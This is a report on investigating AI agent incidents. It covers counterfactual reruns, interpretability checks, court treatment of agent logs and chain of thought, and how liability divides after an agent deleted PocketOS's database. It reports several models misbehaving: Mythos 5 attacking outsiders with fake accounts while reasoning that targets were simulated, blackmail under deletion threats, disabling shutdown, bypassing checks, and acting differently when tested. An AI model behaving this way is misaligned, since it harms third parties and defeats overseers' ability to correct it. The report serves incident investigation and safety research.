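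A correct document would probably have stopped the original $1,200 refund, provided the reruns match the conditions of that night. With the faulty document, the agent pays the refund in about 88 of every 100 runs. It would have paid in at most 6 of those 88 with the correct document too, so the document made the difference in at least 82 of them, or 93%. With the least favourable ends of both intervals, this minimum falls to about 79%.

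The comparison doesn't establish how the wrong figure got into the document, and it is irrelevant to the double payments. All fifty reruns also used the same request, so the investigator should repeat the test with several other requests before describing how the agent generally behaves.

Investigators can also vary the limit in the document. If the limit determines whether the agent pays, the agent should seldom pay $1,200 when the limit is $1,000 and usually pay it when the limit is $2,000. If it pays at every limit above $500, something else about the edited document is probably affecting it.

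### What a deployer can do without the vendor

A company that built its own agent and kept the full requests can carry out all five steps with an ordinary API account. It can edit anything that it or its tools put into the context. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, lists the message history and a snapshot of the files as the minimum. A customer of a finished product can do less on its own. PocketOS, for example, would have needed Cursor's help with the first step.

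Hidden reasoning can spoil the comparison. If the investigator edits the policy document in only one set of reruns, a model such as GPT-6.2 also loses its earlier reasoning in that set, so the two sets differ in two ways. Leaving the earlier reasoning out of both sets solves this, but makes both less like the original run.

Normally, only the vendor of a hosted model can insert sentences into its chain of thought, examine its internal activity or switch off the safety classifiers. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do all of this.

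When a vendor withdraws a model version, the deployer can no longer test the agent that did the harm, and a successor may be a poor substitute. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested several models in the same simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Reruns on the newer version would help a company decide whether the current product is safe to use, but they would be weak evidence of why the older one misbehaved. Doing the reruns early is safer, even if the vendor has agreed to keep the old version.

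### Anthropic's reruns

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) contains the most detailed public reruns of a real incident. Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on the real internet while describing its surroundings as simulated. If that description explained its conduct, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it.

Anthropic restarted the model from two points before the upload, changed or added a tool result, and let it continue for five turns. Some versions contained signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, and others contained signs of a fake one. In reruns from the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, it wrote that the target might be real about 88% of the time when it saw signs of a real system, up from about 11%. It acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of these reruns either way.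 In reruns from the earlier point, it did so roughly 74% to 89% of the time across all versions. The evidence clearly changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on its actions, though noise could be hiding a small one.

A more explicit edit worked better. When a line in the tool result stated that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, none of the reruns uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated way to upload it. So the model responded to the facts about its surroundings, but only when they left almost no room for interpretation.

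Anthropic also inserted a user message reminding the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Position of the reminder | Reruns that stopped at once |
|---|---|
| Last thing in the context | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's continued activity outweighs the instruction. Most deployers put their rules at the start of the context, which may be hundreds of turns before a harmful action. These figures come from one model already well into an attack, so a refund agent's rules may lose their effect much more slowly. But finding the right rule in the system prompt doesn't show that it still had much effect by the time of the incident.

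Good behaviour can also be a fluke rather than a reliable safeguard. In another of the incidents, an unreleased Anthropic research model broke into outsiders' systems, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. Anthropic doesn't know whether every further ten actions would give the model a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping. If so, about half of the runs would stop within 120 actions. If not, some runs might never stop.

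Replacing the company's name with a fictitious one reduced the rate to zero, so the name mattered. Adding a statement to the model's reasoning that the target was real raised the rate to 100%. But even a neutral sentence in the same place gave a rate of 14%, which suggests that inserting text can itself have an effect. An investigator should therefore run a third set of reruns with an irrelevant edit, such as a changed heading in the refund policy.

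Reruns can test a repair as well as a cause. The research model had started its attack after its assigned target shut down. When Anthropic added instructions that let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up within four turns of discovering that the target was down in every rerun. The fix is simple, but investigators might never have thought of it from the model's explanation of its conduct.

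### AISI's replay of its own incident

In October 2026, UK AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of the July incident, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) introduces AISI's study, in which Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was a simulated character.

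The researchers cut off the transcript just before the model submitted the code, had the software compact the transcript into a summary, and edited the summary. The original summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim", so the software had been repeating the model's mistake as fact. In every version, they replaced those words with neutral ones, and then added between 0 and 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They ran each of the nine versions 25 times, for 225 runs per model. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer.

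With about four clarifications, most of Mythos 5's responses described an attack as harmful and out of scope. It still continued attacking in all 25 runs, even with 16 clarifications. Most runs stopped only after Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then 3 of 25 continued (95% interval about 4% to 30%). They counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not all of these runs completed an attack.

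Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The researchers also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 used the most common one, that the maintainer must be a bot because the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers have such a file. In 12% of answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a fake environment, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. None of the bad arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real. Random errors would have supported it some of the time, so this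 is good evidence of a bias towards carrying on.

The companion study, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), covers the nine of AISI's 43 Mythos 5 runs that affected outsiders, and concentrates on the same attack. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports the study's rerun figures. The model began the attack in 83% of reruns that started from early points in the transcript. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. In reruns that started from the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped by itself 2% of the time, and only 5% of the time when the edited transcript made clear that the developers were real.

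Information about real people made a large difference in Anthropic's early reruns but almost none in AISI's. Timing probably explains much of this discrepancy. AISI's reruns began when the model was about to submit the code, after most of the preparation, and their results resemble those of Anthropic's later reruns. The kind of edit may matter too, since Anthropic's early edit was to the model's own reasoning and AISI's was to a summary. An investigator who tested only a late point could wrongly conclude that the agent would have attacked regardless of what it knew.

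AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, and both concluded that its reasoning favoured whatever let it continue. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, and Anthropic calls it biased reasoning. They shared findings while they worked, and both used Claude models to help run or classify the experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two fully independent teams would be. METR is reviewing the material separately.

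XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that explanations differ for why newer models do better. Newer models may be better trained, or they may recognise a test more often. AISI doesn't think it can tell the two apart from its data.

### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also used two interpretability tools to try to check Mythos 5's statements against its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns an activation into a paragraph of English. The other, a template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word, such as "perhaps".

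The template lens found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences where the model called its environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The autoencoder described the environment as real for 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which the model's text called it simulated. It repeatedly gave signs of rationalisation in 103 of the 2,430 follow-up answers (4%) that described the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless.

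These results are weak because autoencoders can produce false descriptions and a template lens only scores single words. The 19% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool describes a truly simulated environment as real. Anthropic points out that a sign of rationalisation, such as the description "building a justification for continuing", may just summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic counted a sign only if it appeared in at least three of five readings, which removes some random errors but not consistent ones.

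Anthropic treats interpretability findings as inconclusive on their own, and says it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more because researchers have more experience with them. A deployer who is offered an interpretability result as proof of what an agent "really thought" should ask the vendor how often the tool gives that result when it is false.

### Model forensics

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses the term "model forensics" for finding out why a model did something alarming. It classes harm as misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and as a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm. The distinction affects which safeguards will work. A filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them may be enough for a confused agent, but an agent that intends to evade its overseers will look for a way past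 it.

The post argues that alarming behaviour has mostly turned out to have a benign explanation once somebody looked closely, and gives ten examples. In one, models threatened with deletion blackmailed people, which looked like self-preservation. Removing an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its goals reduced Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. In another, models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, but stopped once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority.

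The ten cases are good evidence that first impressions can be wrong, but they don't show how often, because they were chosen for the post to make that point. "Benign" is also a broad label. In one of the ten cases, it covers a Claude model that took risky actions because it was too eager to finish the user's task. That explanation may reassure a researcher worried about scheming, but it doesn't help a company that has lost its database. Mythos 5 is hard to classify as benign or not, because nobody has established what it knew.

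The accompanying paper shows how to test such explanations. The researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, a small coding task that it could not finish properly without first fixing many existing errors. In 13% of runs, it violated its instructions by bypassing the check instead, and it often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

If the model was avoiding work, fewer errors should lead to fewer workarounds, and the rate of workarounds did fall smoothly as the researchers removed errors. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised somebody else to leave the errors alone, but it never did. To test whether it would hide what it had done, the researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after a workaround than after honest work. They concluded that the model was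 in some sense lazy, but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They accept that they could easily be wrong, for example because the model recognised the test or misunderstood the choice of review.

### How far to trust a rerun

Reruns are artificial because the outside world has changed since the incident. The agent may have used live services whose replies nobody can reproduce, and a simulated reply can be subtly wrong, such as an error message that the real payment service would never send. The simulator should reuse the original replies where they survive. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between versions than in any single rate, because a flaw that affects both versions roughly equally distorts the difference less. For the refund agent, the gap between 88% and 6% is likewise better evidence than either number alone.

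A model may also recognise that it is in a test, which can distort the results in either direction. It may do things it would not do to real people if it thinks the world is simulated, or behave unusually well if it suspects that somebody is checking its conduct. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's simulated exercises that its tool results were fabricated, and Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the replays for a similar reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. They still think the Mythos 5 results hold up.

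Awareness of being tested seems to be shaping models' choices more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures from its audits, where this happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

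An ordinary business task looks less like a test than a hacking exercise does, but clumsy edits can make it look like one. For example, a policy document that states three times that the limit really is $500 looks fake. The investigator should make edits that could plausibly have appeared in the original, search any available reasoning for remarks about tests, and end some reruns by asking the model what it thinks the task is for.

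Earlier misconduct in the transcript is harder to deal with. A model that continues from a record of its own attack may keep attacking simply because the record contains an attack. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its own reruns. It doesn't matter much if the question is why the agent kept going, but it can invalidate a test of why the agent started. That test has to restart the agent before its first bad step. If the refund agent paid several oversized refunds after 21:40, the investigator should restart it just before the first one, because a context that already contains three such payments may lead it to make a fourth even if the context also includes the correct policy.

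Researchers can avoid the problem by building new scenarios without the original misconduct. AISI did this with 100 simulated exercises, and Mythos 5 again attacked outsiders more often than any other model. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These results make it unlikely that the old transcripts alone caused the attacks in the replays. But a new scenario is less like the original incident, so it is better evidence of the model's general tendencies than of what caused one particular action.

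## Logs and chain of thought as evidence in court

A court faces four separate questions about any record of an agent's run: whether the party holding it has to hand it over, whether it is genuine, whether the judge or jury may consider it, and how much it proves. For example, a chain of thought may be genuine and admissible but still be poor evidence of why the agent acted.

Suppose the retailer with the refund agent sues the contractor that maintains its policy documents. The retailer alleges that the contractor typed a limit of $5,000 instead of $500, and that the agent therefore paid a $1,200 refund. The retailer has the payment service's database log, a chain-of-thought passage that mentions the $5,000 limit, and an expert's reruns of the agent. It has the full text of the agent's reasoning because the agent runs on an open-weight model.

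### What a party has to hand over

In US federal civil cases, a party can demand material that is relevant to a claim or defence, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. Courts have applied this ordinary test to prompts, outputs and chat logs. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a magistrate judge refused one request for AI logs and granted another.

Magistrate Judge Wang (2025), in *Opinion & Order re NYT ChatExplorer Logs*, refused OpenAI and Microsoft's request for every log from ChatExplorer, an internal tool through which New York Times staff use OpenAI's models. The case was about what OpenAI did with the newspaper's articles, so what employees typed into the tool was irrelevant. Cost also counted against the request. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) cites the court's estimate that checking more than 80,000 entries for privilege would take over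 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million.

The newspaper had lost some of these logs. According to Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, the employee responsible for preserving them thought the system kept them for a year, but it kept them for only 90 days. The court imposed no sanction because the logs were irrelevant. A company that lost the transcript of a harmful run in the same way could hardly argue that it was irrelevant.

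The successful request was for ChatGPT users' conversations, and Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million of them. OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringed the newspapers' work. Wang rejected this objection and OpenAI's offer to search for the relevant conversations itself. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards she considered sufficient: a sample of 20 million from tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order. Judge Stein upheld her orders in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

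In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The news organisations later asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and hiding its search tools (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*).

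The transcript of the harmful run will nearly always be relevant in a case about an agent, because it records the event in dispute. Whether other runs must be handed over will be harder to settle. The contractor might want a year of refund transcripts to see whether the agent often ignored limits. The retailer could object to the volume and to the exposure of customers' data, but the ChatGPT orders suggest that a court may order an anonymised sample. They also suggest that a court may reject a company's offer to hand over only what its own search finds.

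A company that shows the court a few helpful sentences of an agent's reasoning should expect to produce the rest. In a New York case in August 2025, a lawyer disclosed part of a ChatGPT transcript, and the court ordered production of all of it.

A party has to produce only what it possesses or controls. If the retailer had used a hosted model, it might have had only a summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted copy it couldn't read. The contractor would then have to subpoena the model vendor, which could ask the court to protect the reasoning as a trade secret.

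English rules define a document as anything that records information. Lewis Silkin's *The duty to preserve documents* (2026) concludes that this can include prompts, outputs, chat history and system logs, but the firm knew of no English case on preserving such material. The employer's duty to preserve documents will often not cover records in an AI tool that an employee used without permission, unless the records are on a device the employer controls.

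### Showing that a record is genuine

To authenticate a record under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, a party only needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the party says it is. An engineer who exported the transcript can testify to that. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a witness can instead describe the system that produced the record and show that it gives accurate results.

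A signed certificate from a qualified person can often replace a witness's testimony that a record is authentic. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as logs. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, which the certifier usually checks by comparing hashes. The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, found only 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that dealt with authentication under Rule 901(b)(9). The party offering the evidence had used that rule in only two of them. Thirteen of the opinions mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge, which is probably the safer choice for an unfamiliar record such as an agent trace. In another of the cases, a Mississippi court rejected certificates for data on a UPS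 truck's movements because they didn't address the system's accuracy. A certificate for an agent's log should therefore explain how the software records each step and which steps it can miss.

The party also has to say exactly what the record is. A certificate can support the claim that "this is the text the model produced before the payment at 21:52". A reasoning summary is a genuine record of what the vendor returned, but it would be wrong to present it as the chain of thought.

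An opponent may allege that the agent tampered with the record. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has a working draft of a Rule 901(c) on AI fabrications. Under the draft, the opponent would first need to present enough evidence for a court to find that an item was fabricated. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than today's. The committee wrote the draft with deepfakes in mind, but its definition includes text, so it could arguably apply to a transcript that an agent had altered. The committee has not proposed the draft for adoption, and only fifteen judges in a federal survey reported dealing with deepfake issues.

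### Why machine output is usually not hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. US courts generally exclude it unless an exception applies, because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, and courts have concluded that output a machine generates on its own doesn't qualify.

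In *United States v. Washington* (2007), prosecutors relied on a blood test that showed alcohol and the drug PCP. The laboratory's director interpreted the printouts in court, but the technicians who ran the machines did not testify. A federal appeals court held, by two votes to one, that the raw data came from the machines and was not the technicians' statement. The defendant therefore had no right to cross-examine the technicians about it.

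In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the defendant said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. The prosecution showed a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates an agent had recorded. The appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically, but that it would have been hearsay if a person had placed and labelled it by hand. The court treated possible software errors as a matter for authentication.

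By this reasoning, the payment service's automatic entry for a $1,200 refund is not hearsay. An employee's note explaining the refund would be hearsay if the retailer offered it to prove that the explanation was true. A party would usually seek to admit such a note under the business-records exception in Rule 803(6). Someone with knowledge of the event must have supplied the information at about the time it happened, and the business must have routinely made and kept such records. The judge can still exclude a record if the opponent shows that it is untrustworthy.

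The business records exception to the hearsay rule often won't help a company introduce its own incident report. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as an ordinary business record, because its main use was in litigation. An opponent can generally use the company's report against it, since a party's own statements are not hearsay when the other side offers them.

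A transcript mixes all these kinds of material, so a lawyer has to go through it entry by entry. In the refund case, the policy document contains a person's statement that the limit is $5,000. The retailer says that statement is false and is offering the document only to show what the agent read. For that purpose, the document is not hearsay.

### Whether that reasoning fits a chain of thought

A chain of thought is probably not hearsay under the wording of Rule 801, which covers only statements made by a person. A model is not a person, and nobody at the retailer or the model vendor wrote the sentence about the refund limit. The Advisory Committee also thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

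The reasons behind the two court decisions apply much less well to chain of thought. A technician can check a blood analyser's measurements against a sample of known strength. When a model writes "I am paying this because the policy allows it", the sentence looks like a witness's explanation, and it can be wrong in some of the same ways. The research on faithfulness shows that a model's stated reasoning often leaves out what influenced the model.

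Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes extending the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he is concerned with ordinary witnesses who repeat what an AI told them, such as a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Expert witnesses already have to show that their AI tools are reliable, but no rule squarely bars the officer's testimony. The same problem could arise if Crane testified that his agent told him it had guessed.

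Bellin's proposal could still allow some such statements, because the exceptions to hearsay would apply too. One covers a speaker's statement of a present intention, which might let in "I'll pay this now". Rule 801 also lets a party use statements by the opponent's agent or employee about matters within that person's role. A customer suing the retailer could argue that this rule covers the refund agent's text. If the proposal became law, the reasoning of a company's AI agents might therefore be easier to use against the company than for it.

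Even if a passage isn't hearsay, a judge can exclude it under Rule 403 when the risk of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. This may be the best objection to admitting a chain of thought. Jurors who read "this would be an attack on the real world" may take it as a confession, however carefully an expert explains the research.

### Proposed Rule 707

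Rule 702 requires a party calling a human expert to show that the expert's opinion is more likely than not reliable. A party might avoid that test by submitting an AI's conclusion with a certificate, or through an employee who only ran the system. The committee drafted Rule 707 to prevent this. The version it published in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert.

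Supporters include the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, which told the committee that such evidence was already reaching courts, especially in criminal cases. The Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered this evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative problem. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that trial lawyers feared the wording would catch routine material such as location data and surveillance footage, and that critics thought the cost of experts would favour rich litigants. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence.

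Some kind of rule seems easier to justify than that draft. A jury can't easily judge an AI's conclusion if nobody in court can explain how the system reached it. But "machine-generated" would include much software that raises no such difficulty. The committee accepted much of this criticism. Its revised text of May 2026 covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side, and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

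The revised rule is not in force. The committee decided to consult technical experts before publishing it again and scheduled a symposium for October 2026. The Texas Law Review essay gives December 2029 as the earliest possible effective date. Even that may be optimistic, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

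Rule 707 would cover only machine output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it, and only when no expert presents it. It would matter most for the tools that investigators use. For example, it would apply to a program's conclusion that step 16 was the decisive error in a failed run. It would not apply to an automatic payment log. The agent's own chain of thought is harder to classify, because a statement such as "I read a limit of $5,000" resembles ordinary witness testimony rather than expert opinion.

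The draft's explanatory note is already a useful checklist. It recommends considering whether others can reproduce or audit the output, whether anyone independent has tested the system, and whether the opposing party has access to it. If a vendor offers an interpretability result from a tool that only its own staff can run, the result would do badly on the last two criteria.

### The English presumption and the Horizon convictions

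English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to prove that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that section after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as a burden that served little purpose. The ordinary presumption for mechanical devices then applied to computers too.

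The Post Office's Horizon cases show how faulty computer records can lead to wrongful convictions. Fujitsu supplied Horizon, an accounting system for branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters. It showed shortfalls that in many cases did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people, most of them in prosecutions by the Post Office itself, of offences such as theft and false accounting. A defendant who blamed the software needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records.

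The Post Office's own conduct also contributed to the wrongful convictions. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them in 2021, it emphasised that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. The presumption and these failures made each other worse, because defendants had to produce evidence of a fault first and couldn't see the records. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

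In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases, and how to distinguish complex software from simple devices such as breathalysers. The consultation closed in April 2025, so anyone who plans to rely on the presumption should check whether the law has changed since then.

For an AI agent, the presumption should at most help to show that the logging software stored the model's text correctly. It doesn't help to show that the text is true, because a model can write a misleading explanation without malfunctioning.

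English hearsay law is also less of an obstacle than US law. In civil cases, the Civil Evidence Act 1995 allows hearsay and leaves the judge to decide its weight. In criminal cases, if machine output depends on information a person supplied, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 requires the prosecution to prove that the information was accurate. For example, the prosecution could not rely on an agent's calculation of a loss without proving that the figures a person typed in were accurate.

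### Free assessment in Germany

German civil courts have no general rule against hearsay. Under section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the judge decides whether a fact is true after considering all the evidence and the hearing, and must give reasons. The judge must be convinced enough to silence reasonable doubt for practical purposes, but need not be absolutely certain. A party could therefore easily put a chain of thought before the court, and the dispute would be about how much weight to give it.

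The evidence may be harder to obtain because German procedure has no equivalent of broad US discovery. A court can still order a party or a third party to produce particular documents, and EU product liability law has its own disclosure rules. German courts also prefer experts they appoint themselves, and treat a report from a party's expert as part of that party's argument. The retailer would therefore benefit from preserving everything a court-appointed expert would need to repeat the reruns.

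### Three items from the refund case

The retailer's three pieces of evidence would probably fare as follows in a US federal court:

| Question | Payment database log | Chain-of-thought passage | Expert's reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the party hand it over? | Yes; the contractor can also subpoena the payment service | Yes, with the rest of the run | Yes, including failed and discarded runs the expert considered |
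| Is it genuine? | Certificate for the log and a hash for the copy | The same, for the text and its place in the run | The expert explains how they were done, and the saved runs confirm it |
| Is it admissible? | Yes, for automatic entries | Probably, subject to Rule 403 | If the method satisfies Rule 702 |
| What does it prove? | That the refund happened, when and for how much | That the model had noted the wrong limit | That the wrong limit probably made the difference |

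The payment service's log is the easiest evidence to use because the service has no reason to favour either side, but the log contains nothing about why the agent paid.

The chain of thought adds a link between the policy document and the payment. The retailer should offer it only for that purpose, together with the tool result that shows the document arriving at 21:40. If the retailer's lawyer tells the jury that the chain of thought reveals the agent's reason, the contractor can call an expert on chain-of-thought faithfulness, and much of the trial may become an argument about language models.

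The reruns are the best evidence of cause, since the agent usually paid when given the faulty document and rarely when given the correct one. Under Rule 702, the expert would need sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied to this incident. US courts also generally require an experiment that re-creates an event to be run under conditions substantially similar to the original ones. The contractor's lawyer will therefore ask whether the model version was the same, whether any context was missing, and who wrote the simulated replies.

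Judges who apply Rule 702 often consider a method's known error rate, which here would be how often reruns point to the wrong cause. Nobody seems to have measured that on a good set of incidents with known causes. The expert can give the statistical uncertainty in the two payment rates, but that is a different measure. The expert can partly make up for the missing error rate by giving the contractor everything it needs to repeat the test.

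### No ruling yet on why an agent acted

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a chain of thought can prove why an agent acted, or on reruns offered for that purpose. The decisions on chatbot records mostly concern who may see them, and the cases on machine output concern instruments and ordinary software.

A lawyer can argue only by analogy about whether a chain of thought is admissible, and two judges could reasonably reach different results. Either side should ask for a ruling before trial so that it doesn't build its case on a passage the jury never sees. The first decisions will probably come from trial courts, whose rulings do not bind other judges.

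Until there is clearer legal authority, a company should be able to prove its case without the chain of thought. The retailer can do this with the document's edit history, the payment log, the reruns and evidence of how the agent's behavior changed after 21:40. It should still preserve the full chain of thought, because the contractor may find a passage that helps its case. If the agent had also written "the customer is angry, so I'll pay whatever the limit is", the retailer would have to explain that sentence to the court.

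## Dividing responsibility between vendor, deployer and staff

Once a company has established what its agent did, it still has to work out who should bear the loss. The facts come first, because a contract claim, a negligence suit and a decision about an employee all depend on them. For each safeguard that could have prevented or reduced the harm, the investigator should ask who controlled it, who knew it was weak, and what each party had promised about it.

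### The safeguards at PocketOS

The table lists answers to these questions for the PocketOS deletion. Many entries come from Crane, so an investigator would check them against Cursor's and Railway's records.

| Safeguard | Who controlled it | Who knew of a weakness | Promises and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Anthropic | Anthropic's standard terms warn customers of errors | No promise that outputs are free of errors |
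| Agent defaults | Cursor, and PocketOS through its settings | Cursor staff had admitted a critical bug in another safeguard, Plan Mode, in December 2025 | Documentation advertised "Destructive Guardrails" |
| Token permissions | Railway designed the options; Crane created the token | Customers had asked for narrower tokens for years, according to Crane | Crane says he saw no warning |
| Token storage | PocketOS | Crane says he didn't know what the token could do | None known |
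| Delay before deletion | Railway | Railway, which had a delay in its dashboard but not its API | None known for the API |
| Backups | Railway kept them; PocketOS could keep its own | Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups | Railway marketed the backups as protection for data |
| Supervision | PocketOS | Not known | Cursor recommended human approval for privileged operations |

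Railway is most open to blame for the lack of a delay before its API deleted volumes. Its dashboard already had such a delay, so Railway knew that people delete volumes by mistake and how to protect them. Customers could not have added the delay to the API themselves. Railway added it only after the incident, according to Abdelwahab. In a US federal court, Rule of Evidence 407 would stop PocketOS from using that change to prove negligence, but PocketOS could use it to show that a delay was feasible if Railway denied this.

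PocketOS is most open to blame for its backups. Crane calls the warning in Railway's documentation "buried", but PocketOS could have read it and kept a recent copy elsewhere. One participant in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum's thread on Railway's help forum, had done roughly that after reading Crane's post. Commenters in the thread also disagree about the token. One calls the scope of Railway's tokens dangerous, and another blames PocketOS for leaving a production key in a random file.

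Cursor's share of the responsibility depends on records that nobody has published. According to Crane, Cursor's documentation stated that the guardrails "can stop" destructive tool calls, which doesn't promise that they will. An investigator would need to know whether the guardrails were on, whether they covered a web request sent from the command line, and whether anyone at PocketOS clicked through a prompt.

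Anthropic's share is the hardest to assess. The model produced the deletion request, but nobody has published how often it would do so in the same situation or whether another model would do better. Crane left the model vendor's responsibility for a later post.

The investigator should also work out how much of the loss occurred at each stage of the incident. Crane writes that he alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes and received a reply, but in the same post he complains that the chief executive had not responded publicly. Leib reports that the recovery took only 30 minutes once the two were in touch, so much of Saturday's disruption may have resulted from the time it took to reach somebody who could restore the data. The timestamps on the messages and support tickets would show who caused that delay.

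A narrower token, a delay before deletion, or an approval prompt that somebody read carefully would probably have prevented the loss by itself. More than one party could therefore have prevented the whole loss, so counting rows in the table won't give each party's percentage of responsibility. Courts and negotiators set the shares, and they also consider how serious each failure was.

### What vendors' contracts leave with the deployer

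A vendor's contract may put most of the loss on the deployer even if the vendor controlled the weakest safeguard. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, provide the service "as is" and make customers responsible for judging whether an output needs human review. They exclude compensation for lost data, revenue and profits, and cap all other liability, including for negligence and product liability, at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

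OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers who use its own agents, which it calls "dots", and related features responsible for the agent's actions, suitable oversight and any payments. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such terms, dates this clause to 30 September 2026 in its *Provision record*. The clause may not cover an agent that a company builds itself on OpenAI's API. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* made API customers solely responsible for how they used outputs. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* describes a 12-month cap in the newer agreement as well.

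| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None on the quality of the service | Older terms: the service will match its documentation in all material respects |
| Cap | Fees for the previous 12 months | The same |
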